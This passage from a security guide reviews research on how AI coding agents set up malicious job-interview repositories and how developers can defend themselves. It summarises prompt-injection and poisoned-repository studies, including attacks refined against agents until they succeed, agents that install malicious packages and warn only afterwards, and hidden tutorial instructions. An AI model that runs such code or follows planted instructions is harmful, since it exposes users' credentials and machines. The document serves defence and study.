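Agents ran the install command for a misspelled package name in 91 runs, and in 68 of those they corrected or reported the mistake only afterwards. Bagmar and Saraf call this install-then-flag and count it as a failure, because a real malicious package could already have run its code.

Opus 4.8 also installed every vulnerable version, then named the vulnerability in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI. The other seven pairs of model and agent never mentioned it.

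Whether a late warning helps depends on when the code runs. A vulnerable package does no harm until someone exploits it, so the developer has time to upgrade. An npm install script runs during installation, so a late warning doesn't help. With a Python wheel, a warning before the first import could still protect the developer, but the setup request in these experiments included an import check, which left little time for a warning.

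The late warnings show that the models can recognise these attacks. In a further test, Sonnet installed the malicious `httpclient` in all ten runs. When the researchers then asked it for a quick security review of what it had installed, it identified the package every time.

### The error message that agents ignored

In all 90 runs, the nine pairs refused the package that an error message suggested. The agent in the 0DIN demonstration, however, followed an error message that repeated Axiom's setup notes. The results may differ because that message matched the project's own documentation.

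Bagmar and Saraf's other results fit this explanation. In one project the README and the configuration file disagreed about a package's name, and every pair caught the attack in every run. But when the documentation consistently pointed to an untrusted registry, most agents used it. Agents seem to check whether a project's files agree with one another, and an attacker who writes all the files can easily make them agree.

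Agreement can't be the whole explanation, though. Opus and Sonnet refused to run the poisoned `make setup` in Claude Code even though its README described the command as necessary. The project also didn't need the suggested package, because it already had a module of that name, whereas Axiom did need initialising. In many Codex runs that module loaded and the error never appeared, so the perfect score includes runs in which the agent had nothing to refuse.

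The two findings therefore don't contradict each other. Documentation is the most likely reason for the difference, but a proper test would have to give agents the same error message with and without a matching line in the README, and with and without the module that made the package unnecessary.

### Agents compared with people

Bagmar and Saraf had no human control group, so their rates can't show that agents run the attack more often than developers do. The nearest comparison they cite is by Singla and colleagues, who examined 117,062 dependency changes. In pull requests, agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for people. The difference is real but small, and it concerns changes to existing projects, where developers may give agents different work from what they do themselves.

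### Malicious code inside the repository

Unlike most fake interview projects, Bagmar and Saraf's twelve projects contained no malicious code of their own. None of them closely matched ChocoPoC either. An agent that checked names, sources and versions perfectly could still have installed ChocoPoC's package, frint, from the official registry.

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested a package that comes closer. The tests used OpenClaw, an AI agent that works on the user's computer and can also handle email, chat and payments. The repository looked like a set of developer tools, but one of its modules ran malicious code as soon as a program imported it. Its four versions respectively searched for cryptocurrency wallet files, disabled the firewall, forwarded a summary of private email and sent cryptocurrency to the attacker.

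All four attacks succeeded with GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, and two of the four succeeded with Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers warn that four cases are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Even if all four attacks succeed, the true rate could be only about 50%.

The same study included an online Rust tutorial with the attacker's instructions for the agent hidden in it. The user asked OpenClaw to follow the tutorial's setup steps, much as a developer would with a README. The hidden instructions failed in all 50 cases for four of the models and succeeded in 10 of 50 for Gemini. The comparison with the package cases is only suggestive because there were so few of them, but models may resist hidden instructions better than ordinary setup steps that run harmful code.

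### How the request changes the outcome

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the developer asks the agent for something other than setup. Its benchmark, CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), uses 20 well-known open-source projects, including React, axios and youtube-dl. The researchers added code that read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to a server they controlled. In half the cases, the theft command was in a file that the task would normally use. In the other half, that file started a script hidden deeper in the project.

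The agent received one of four tasks, phrased in one of four ways, with one of three sets of background instructions. Combining these with the 20 projects and two hiding places gave 1,920 runs, all with GPT-5.4 in Codex. The agent could run any command without approval. An attack succeeded if the server received the stolen file. Another language model read the transcripts and judged whether the agent had warned about the malicious code, and its judgements closely matched those of human reviewers.

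| Request | Attack succeeded | Agent raised an alert | Task done and no data stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install and run the project | 24.9% | 34.9% | 50.0% |
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% | 34.9% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% | 44.7% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% | 36.7% |

A request to install and run the project led to theft in about a quarter of the trials. Most of Bagmar and Saraf's registry attacks succeeded much more often, perhaps because an extra registry is harder to recognise as malicious than a command that sends a system file to a stranger's server.

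The figures are low for bug fixes and new features, where the agent mostly edited particular files and had less reason to run the poisoned ones. It almost never raised an alert during those tasks, so the low figures don't mean that it was more careful.

Zhu and colleagues argue that an agent treats setup files as something to inspect and test files as something to run. In one axios project, the agent noticed a suspicious install script during setup but ran a poisoned test file without comment. Even among runs in which the agent had opened the poisoned file, the attack succeeded more often in test runs (51.3%) than in setup runs (26.4%).

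But the researchers also changed where they put the malicious code. It was in a build file for the setup task and in a test file for the other three. A network connection may look less odd in a test. To separate the two explanations, they would have had to give agents the same poisoned file with different requests.

The phrasing of the request mattered less, though very short, vague requests reduced the success rate from 25.8% to 20.5%. This was the only difference between phrasings that was statistically significant after allowing for the task and background instructions. One passage in the paper suggests that a vague request makes the agent explore more and discover the poisoned files, while another says that the agent does less and stops before it reaches them. The second explanation is more convincing, because short requests did not lead to more alerts and the agent opened the poisoned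 files about as often. In one pair of runs, the shorter request led to 37 tool calls instead of 52, and two test commands instead of six.

Adding security rules to the background instructions increased the share of runs with an alert from 10.5% to 14.8%, but the attack's success rate barely changed, at 22.3% with the rules and 22.6% without them. Zhu and colleagues say the alert often came too late to stop the theft, which is the same problem as when an agent installs something first and flags it afterwards.

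They also compared four pairs of harness and model without any added instructions:

| Harness and model | Setup: attack succeeded | Setup: alert | Tests: attack succeeded | Tests: alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 29.6% | 30.9% | 44.7% | 8.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 23.8% | 36.2% | 41.9% | 10.6% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 21.8% | 13.1% | 2.5% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% | 20.1% | 12.2% | 11.5% |

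Running tests was the riskier request for all four agents, but for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, the difference was less than one percentage point. Few attacks on OpenCode succeeded in the test task, and it raised very few alerts. It must usually have avoided the attack without noticing it, so its low rate may be due more to what it ran than to how carefully it looked.

### Repositories that had already fooled an agent

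Attackers can test a repository on a commercial agent before publishing it, and rewrite it if the agent flags it. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) automates this process. Its system adds malicious code to a legitimate project at a point that the agent's task is likely to reach, then revises the code for up to three rounds to get the agent to run it without detecting the attack.

The system succeeded with 384 of 536 attempted combinations of project and payload, or 71.6%. The rate was 64.7% against Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and between 73% and 75% against the three other agents. Backdoors worked in 96% of attempts and data theft in 56%. These rates are for an attacker who can practise on the victim's agent, so they aren't directly comparable with the results of a single attempt. The tasks also went well beyond plain setup requests, to include deployment, bug fixing and performance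 work.

The 384 successful repositories make up a benchmark called TrojanBench. Yang and colleagues replayed them with four harnesses and twelve models to test whether an attack developed against one agent would work on another. Data-theft attacks worked on another agent 59% of the time. Those developed against Opus 4.8 in Claude Code succeeded in 78.6% of replays on the other three agents, while those developed against the other three worked on Claude Code only 32.3% of the time.

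TrojanBench also includes models released after the ones Bagmar and Saraf tested, and the newer models weren't always safer. In Claude Code, the attacks succeeded in 25.5% of runs with Opus 5 and 30.5% with Sonnet 5. GPT-5.6-Sol ran 63.5% of them in Codex. On matched repositories, the average rate fell from 55.7% with GLM-5.2 to 28.4% with its successor, GLM-5.3. The June results are therefore out of date as a ranking of products, but later models are still vulnerable.

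Every attack in the benchmark had already worked against at least one agent. The percentages therefore show how often proven attacks also work against other agents, and a typical malicious repository on GitHub may be much less effective.

### Does the model or the harness matter more?

Yang and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than the harness. When they changed the model and kept the harness, the average attack success rate changed by 22 to 31 percentage points. Changing the harness changed it by at most 9.1 points, and by less than 3 for Opus 4.8. They advise developers to choose a safe model before choosing an agent for its tools.

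This seems to conflict with Bagmar and Saraf, who found results that reversed completely when they changed the harness. Part of the difference comes from averaging. Across the five attacks that used an untrusted registry, Sonnet 4.6 caught 26 of 50 in Claude Code and 20 of 50 in Copilot CLI. Those totals are fairly close, but on two of the five attacks the score went from perfect to zero or the reverse, so an average can hide the result that matters to a particular victim.

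Yang and colleagues also made all four harnesses use the same tool protocol, which may have removed some of the differences that ordinary users would encounter. CIPR provides evidence against their conclusion too. GPT-5.4 ran the attack in 44.7% of test runs in Codex but 13.1% in OpenCode, a gap as large as any that Yang and colleagues found between models. Together, the studies suggest that a developer can't infer an agent's safety from its model alone, although Opus 4.8 did comparatively well in both studies that tested it.

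### From experiments to real victims

All of these rates come from tests that researchers ran on their own machines and accounts. Yang and colleagues call one set of their tests real-world validation. In those tests, 20 of their repositories succeeded 90% of the time against the commercial agent Workbuddy and 75% of the time against another, Dumate. Both agents were real products, but the researchers controlled the repositories and the mailboxes that received the stolen data.

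It is hard to tell from public figures how often the same thing happens to developers, because package registries count a download the same way whether a person or an agent ran the command. Bagmar and Saraf list tracing installations to particular agents as future work. Confirming a case would require evidence such as the agent's command log from an infected machine, showing that the agent installed or started the malicious project.

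Suspected North Korean hackers altered Claude Code settings in a real attack, but that case doesn't establish how often coding agents run malicious code from lure repositories, because the attack didn't require an agent to set one up.

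## Defences for developers and for coding agents

No defence in the table blocks every execution trigger, and attackers can connect the same malware to several triggers at once. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes a worm called Miasma that started one program from seven configuration files for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor, VS Code and the package managers npm, Composer and Bundler. A developer who had turned off automatic tasks in VS Code could still have started the worm by installing the project or opening it in a coding agent.

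| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the offer with the company | Every trigger, if the check exposes the fake | Malicious code in a real company's repository |
| Restricted Mode | Folder-open tasks and other project code that the editor would run | Anything the developer starts in a separate terminal |
| `--ignore-scripts` | npm install scripts | Code that runs when the application starts |
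| Disposable machine without credentials | No trigger, but the malware has little to steal | Anything the developer copies into the machine or shares with it |
| Limited network access | Payload downloads and uploads of stolen data | A payload already in the project, and traffic to permitted services |
| Approval of each agent command | Commands that the user recognises as harmful | Harmful code behind ordinary commands, and programs the harness starts by itself |
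| Removal by the host | Later downloads | Copies of the repository and machines already infected |

### Checking the offer

Developers who recognise a fake job offer before downloading anything don't need the other defences. In September 2026, the Rust Project warned that attackers were inviting its members and the maintainers of popular packages to video calls about jobs or collaborations, then pressing them during the call to install something or run a command. Zorz (2026), in *North Korea's job interview scam runs both ways*, reports that the attackers had set up company profiles convincing enough to pass a quick check. The Rust Project advises maintainers to be wary of unsolicited approaches and, where possible, to set up the call themselves.

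That protects them from a fake meeting link but not from the attacker's repository. For job seekers, Tom's Hardware's *North Korea used job interviews to deploy malware on 30,000 devices* recommends applying directly to the company and asking it to confirm any doubtful opening. Candidates should look up the company's contact details themselves, because a fake recruiter can supply a fake colleague to vouch for him.

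Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agencies behind the September advisory also advise employers to verify applicants' identities, restrict which credentials and source code contractors can reach, and consider the risks that subcontractors bring. Restricting access also helps when an honest contractor has run a malicious interview test, because the attacker gets only what that contractor could reach.

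### Restricted Mode and a look at the files

The agencies advise developers to open an unknown project in Restricted Mode and check any `tasks.json` file before running it. Microsoft suggests keeping such code in a separate parent folder so that it doesn't inherit trust. Jamf, which makes security software for Apple devices, also recommends reviewing a repository's contents before trusting it, according to TechRadar's *North Korean hackers target Microsoft Virtual Studio Code*.

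Checking the task file takes a minute and can expose a common trigger, but a clean task file rules out only that trigger. Datadog Security Labs published a broader search command that checks the configuration files of coding agents, editors and containers, among other places, for settings that can start a program or change which program runs. The researchers warn that an empty result doesn't prove a repository safe, because a setting can refer to another file and the search can't cover every mechanism. They also advise inspecting the exact version of the project that will run, since a later update could add a new trigger.

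Bisi (2026), in *Shift Left Starts in the IDE*, recommends using Restricted Mode to review code. But a job candidate usually has to run the project too, and Alcaraz and Solanki point out that she is under strong pressure to trust the interviewer's folder. VS Code's design added to this pressure for years. According to Techzine's *Misuse of VS Code tasks poses risk to developers*, the old trust dialog visually emphasised the button for continuing and described the risks only in its text.

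### Why disabling install scripts isn't enough

Suppose the malicious npm package in Tidewatch contains the same code in both an install script and the module that the application loads. If the developer installs the project with `--ignore-scripts`, npm downloads the package but skips the script, so the attacker's code doesn't run during installation.

She then starts the server. Node.js loads the package because Tidewatch depends on it, and the second copy of the code runs with her permissions. The option she used a minute earlier stops neither this copy nor the malicious back-end module, which is part of Tidewatch and never needed an install script.

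Fake recruiters have checked that their victims ran the code. IT Brew's *suspected north korean group appears to still be hoaxing devs* (2024) covers a report on a campaign called VMConnect, in which a candidate had to fix a bug in a project. After he submitted his changes, the recruiter asked for screenshots of the fixed bug to confirm that he had run the project on his machine.

The option is still worth using because many malicious packages rely on install scripts, and skipping those scripts lets the developer read the files npm delivered before any of them run.

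### A disposable machine with nothing in it

Datadog Security Labs recommends that developers treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. Tom's Hardware suggests setting up a virtual machine just for a job interview. Every trigger can still run malicious code there, but the attacker only gets access to an almost empty machine, which the developer deletes afterwards.

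How well a container protects her depends mostly on what she shares with it. Say she runs Tidewatch in a container but gives it access to her home folder so she can keep using her normal editor. She also copies in an environment file with her real database password, because the server won't start without one. The malware can now read her SSH keys, her browser data and the password, just as it could on her own machine. The container may stop it from changing her operating system, but an attacker who wants credentials doesn't need to do that. She could have started the server with a made-up password and an empty test database instead.

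The same problem affects the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux programs on a Windows computer. By default, WSL gives those programs access to the Windows files, though a developer might think of it as a separate machine. NTT Security found that the StoatWaffle malware checks whether it is running in WSL and, if so, targets the Windows user's files.

The developer should also create the environment herself. Many repositories include settings for a development container, and these can contain `initializeCommand`, which runs on the developer's own computer and not in the container. It is one of several commands in these settings that Datadog's search looks for.

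A project that shows no sign of malware in a virtual machine may still be unsafe to run on the developer's main computer. The fourth version of OtterCookie checks for a virtual environment, and NTT Security assumes that the attackers wanted to separate records of test machines from those of real infections. They could also use this information to decide which machines receive more malware. The virtual machine protects the developer because her data isn't on it, whether or not she detects the malware.

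### Limiting the network

Most of the fake interview projects download a payload and then send out stolen data. If Tidewatch's container can connect only to the npm registry, the back-end module can do neither. A payload inside an npm package would still run and could damage files in the container, but it couldn't send anything to the attacker's server.

A list of permitted addresses may still let in malware hosted on a service that a developer permits for her own work. ChocoPoC's operators stored their trojan on Mapbox, and fake recruiters have used Vercel. The restrictions also have to cover DNS, because the script in the 0DIN demonstration used DNS to fetch its command.

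Blocking the network also breaks projects that need it. If Tidewatch gets its tide tables from a public weather service, for example, the page will load without them, and the candidate can't easily tell whether the cause is her firewall or a bug she was supposed to fix. She could allow that one address after reading the code that uses it, or replace the service with a file of made-up tide data. Either would take time that the interviewer may not want to give her.

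Coding agents run into the same difficulty. In one of their tests, Bagmar and Saraf gave Codex full access so that it could reach both PyPI and the attacker's registry. With the network blocked, they couldn't have told whether an agent distrusted the registry or just couldn't connect to it. The setting has "danger" in its name, but a developer whose installation keeps failing may well choose it and leave it on.

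### Removal by the host

When GitHub or GitLab removes a malicious repository, it protects everyone who hasn't yet downloaded it, with no effort on their part. But removal doesn't help developers who have already been compromised, and attackers can publish the same project again from another account. Techzine notes that the repository Jamf investigated is gone, but similar ones keep appearing.

According to Trend Micro, the group behind the fake interviews stores payloads on a blockchain, partly so that takedowns have little effect. Removing a malicious package from a registry works better, but developers can't control when that happens.

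### Approving each command

An agent's harness can ask the user to approve or refuse each command before running it. Bagmar and Saraf ran their agents without a person present, so their results don't show how often users would have refused.

In the interview version of Tidewatch, the developer might see a request to run `npm install` and another to run `npm start`. She asked for both commands, so she would have no reason to refuse them unless she already knew about the malicious package or the server module. Command approval also doesn't cover hooks and tool servers that the harness starts by itself.

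Prompt fatigue also weakens approval prompts, because a setup can take dozens of commands, almost all harmless. If a developer turns approvals off to save time, the only remaining check is the agent's own judgement.

It makes more sense to let the agent work freely inside an isolated environment and ask for approval only when a command would reach outside it. Vendors support parts of this approach. Anthropic offers guidance on isolation, for example, and Codex has a separate approval step for hooks, but neither measure checks what an approved program does once it runs.

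Bagmar and Saraf suggest making the questions that the harness still asks developers more informative. The harness would first open the dependency list, which can hide a registry that the install command doesn't show, and then show where each package comes from. It would install packages from PyPI and from private registries the user had already configured, ask about any unknown registry, and block unencrypted sources. A developer can answer a question about an unknown registry without reading the whole project.

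### Telling the agent to be careful

Adding a security instruction to the setup request takes almost no effort. Bagmar and Saraf tested three such instructions with three OpenAI models in Codex, against a registry hidden in the dependency list and a package version with a known vulnerability. Each percentage comes from 15 runs, five with each model.

| Instruction added to the setup request | Hidden registry caught | Vulnerable version caught |
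|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Be careful about security | 33% | 0% |
| Verify package names and sources, and warn about anything suspicious | 87% | 0% |
| Flag any source other than PyPI, and refuse undeclared packages that error messages suggest | 93% | 0% |

The two specific instructions clearly helped against the hidden registry. The vague one may have had no effect, because the same models caught that attack at nearly the same rate (9 of 30 runs) in the main experiment, without any security instruction.

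None of the instructions mentioned versions, and no model refused the vulnerable version, even though one model's output called it "quite old". In a separate test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check every version against known vulnerabilities. It then refused in all ten runs, compared with two out of ten without the instruction. This test used only one package and a different model, so it doesn't show that the OpenAI models would have improved as much.

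The models could apply what they already knew once the instruction named the danger. A good checklist is therefore useful, but a developer can list only the dangers she has thought of. The strongest instruction in the table named the exact option the attack used, which few developers would do unless they already knew about the attack. Security rules barely changed how often the attack succeeded when Zhu and colleagues hid the malicious code in the project itself.

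Sonnet's reviews after installation always identified the malicious package, but too late to stop it. On a real machine, the developer would at least know to change her passwords and keys. Bagmar and Saraf recommend that harnesses carry out this review by default. A developer can get more from it by asking for it before the agent installs anything and telling the agent only to read files. The AI Now Institute's researchers found that agents sometimes ran harmful code during a security test, so "check whether this is safe" isn't a clear enough instruction.

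### A check before each installation

Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. It is a program of about 400 lines of Python that Claude Code runs as a hook before every shell command. The hook lets a command through unless it is a pip installation. For those, it checks:

1. whether the package's name closely resembles that of a popular package
2. whether the package exists on PyPI
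3. whether its first release is less than 30 days old
4. whether the command uses a registry outside a short trusted list
5. whether a dependency list contains a hidden registry or a vulnerable version
6. whether the command changes pip's configuration file
7. whether a public database lists a vulnerability in the requested version that a later version fixes

If any check finds a problem, the hook blocks the command and gives the agent the reason. For example, if the agent tries to install `azurecore`, the hook ignores the missing hyphen, matches the name to `azure-core` and blocks the installation before pip downloads anything. The agent can then correct the name or tell the user. Tools such as npm's security audit use similar data but report problems after installation, when any install scripts have already run.

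The hook caught ten of the eleven attacks it was designed for. It missed the package that an error message suggested, because that was a genuine PyPI package with an ordinary name. All the models had refused that package, but none had refused the vulnerable versions that the hook caught, so using both covers more attacks than either alone.

To estimate false alarms, the researchers ran the name and source checks on the 1,000 most-downloaded PyPI packages. The hook flagged five, all with names one letter away from another package's, such as `tomli` and `toml`. At that rate of 0.5%, a project that used a dozen of the 1,000 packages, chosen at random, would have about a 6% chance of a false alarm. Using other registries could cause many more false alarms. PyTorch's own registry isn't on the trusted list in the published outline, so people who install PyTorch from there would get a warning unless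 they added the registry to the list.

The researchers call the hook a demonstration and describe several gaps. It reads the command the agent is about to run, so it misses installations whose command names no package, such as `uv sync`, which installs whatever the project's configuration lists. It also misses build tools inside the project. The researchers tested it on attacks they had built it to catch, and an attacker who knew about it could adapt.

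According to the same outline, the hook would allow `make setup`, because the agent's command doesn't mention pip. But Bagmar and Saraf count the poisoned `make setup` project among the ten the hook caught, presumably because they tested the pip command that `make` would have run.

For the attacks in this reference, the most serious gap is that the hook never reads the project's code, so it would let through Tidewatch's back-end module and the script in the 0DIN demonstration. The hook also covers only Python, while most of the documented interview projects use JavaScript. It might not have stopped ChocoPoC either. The package frint was about a month old when YesWeHack received the exploit, which is close to the hook's age limit. The malware was in another package, skytext, which wouldn't have appeared in the command because it was installed as a dependency of frint.

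### An unknown interview task, step by step

Suppose the developer receives Tidewatch from a recruiter she doesn't know and wants to do the test herself. She could proceed in this order:

1. She finds the company's contact details on her own and asks whether the vacancy and the recruiter are real. If she gets no confirmation, she stops.
2. She creates a new virtual machine on a computer that doesn't belong to her employer. She shares no folders with it, leaves the shared clipboard off, and doesn't log in to her browser, password manager or GitHub account there.
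3. She downloads the project inside the virtual machine and opens it in Restricted Mode. She reads the task file, `package.json` and the files that start the server, looking for code that fetches a program and runs it. If she finds any, she stops.
4. She installs the packages with `--ignore-scripts` and lets the machine connect only to the npm registry. If the project needs a skipped script, she reads it before running it.
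5. She blocks the registry as well, puts invented values in the environment file and starts the application. If it needs an outside service, she finds out why before she allows the connection.
6. She sends the recruiter the text of her changes and any screenshots he wants, then deletes the virtual machine. She doesn't upload the project to her own GitHub account, where a colleague might run it.

If a recruiter insists that a developer run the test on her ordinary computer, she should refuse, because a real employer has little reason to care where she runs a web application. Alcaraz's interviewer kept urging him to use his own machine.

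If she wants an agent to do the setup, she still has to check the offer and create the virtual machine herself. The rest changes as follows:

1. She installs the agent inside the virtual machine and gives it a separate API key with a low spending limit. Malware could steal this key, so it shouldn't be the one she uses for work. The machine also has to reach the vendor's servers, so she can't switch the network off completely.
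2. Before she starts the agent, she removes the project's agent settings, including the `.claude`, `.codex` and `.cursor` folders and the `.mcp.json` file. Otherwise the harness might run a program from them as soon as she trusts the folder.
3. She tells the agent that the code came from an unknown recruiter and that it may read files but not run or install anything. She asks it to list what each setup command starts, where each package comes from, which versions have known vulnerabilities, and where the project downloads code or sends data.
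4. She reads the list and decides whether to continue. If she does, the agent installs the packages with scripts disabled. For a Python project, she can add the pre-install check.
5. She restricts the network to the agent's vendor and any service she has approved, and only then allows the agent to start the application.
6. She copies out the text of the changes, deletes the virtual machine and cancels the API key.

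If a developer or her coding agent has already run a malicious project on her normal computer, deleting the folder isn't enough, because some of this malware also alters other programs. She should disconnect the computer and change her passwords and keys from a different computer, starting with those that give access to money or to her employer's systems. She should tell her employer, and reinstall the operating system on the affected computer before using it again.
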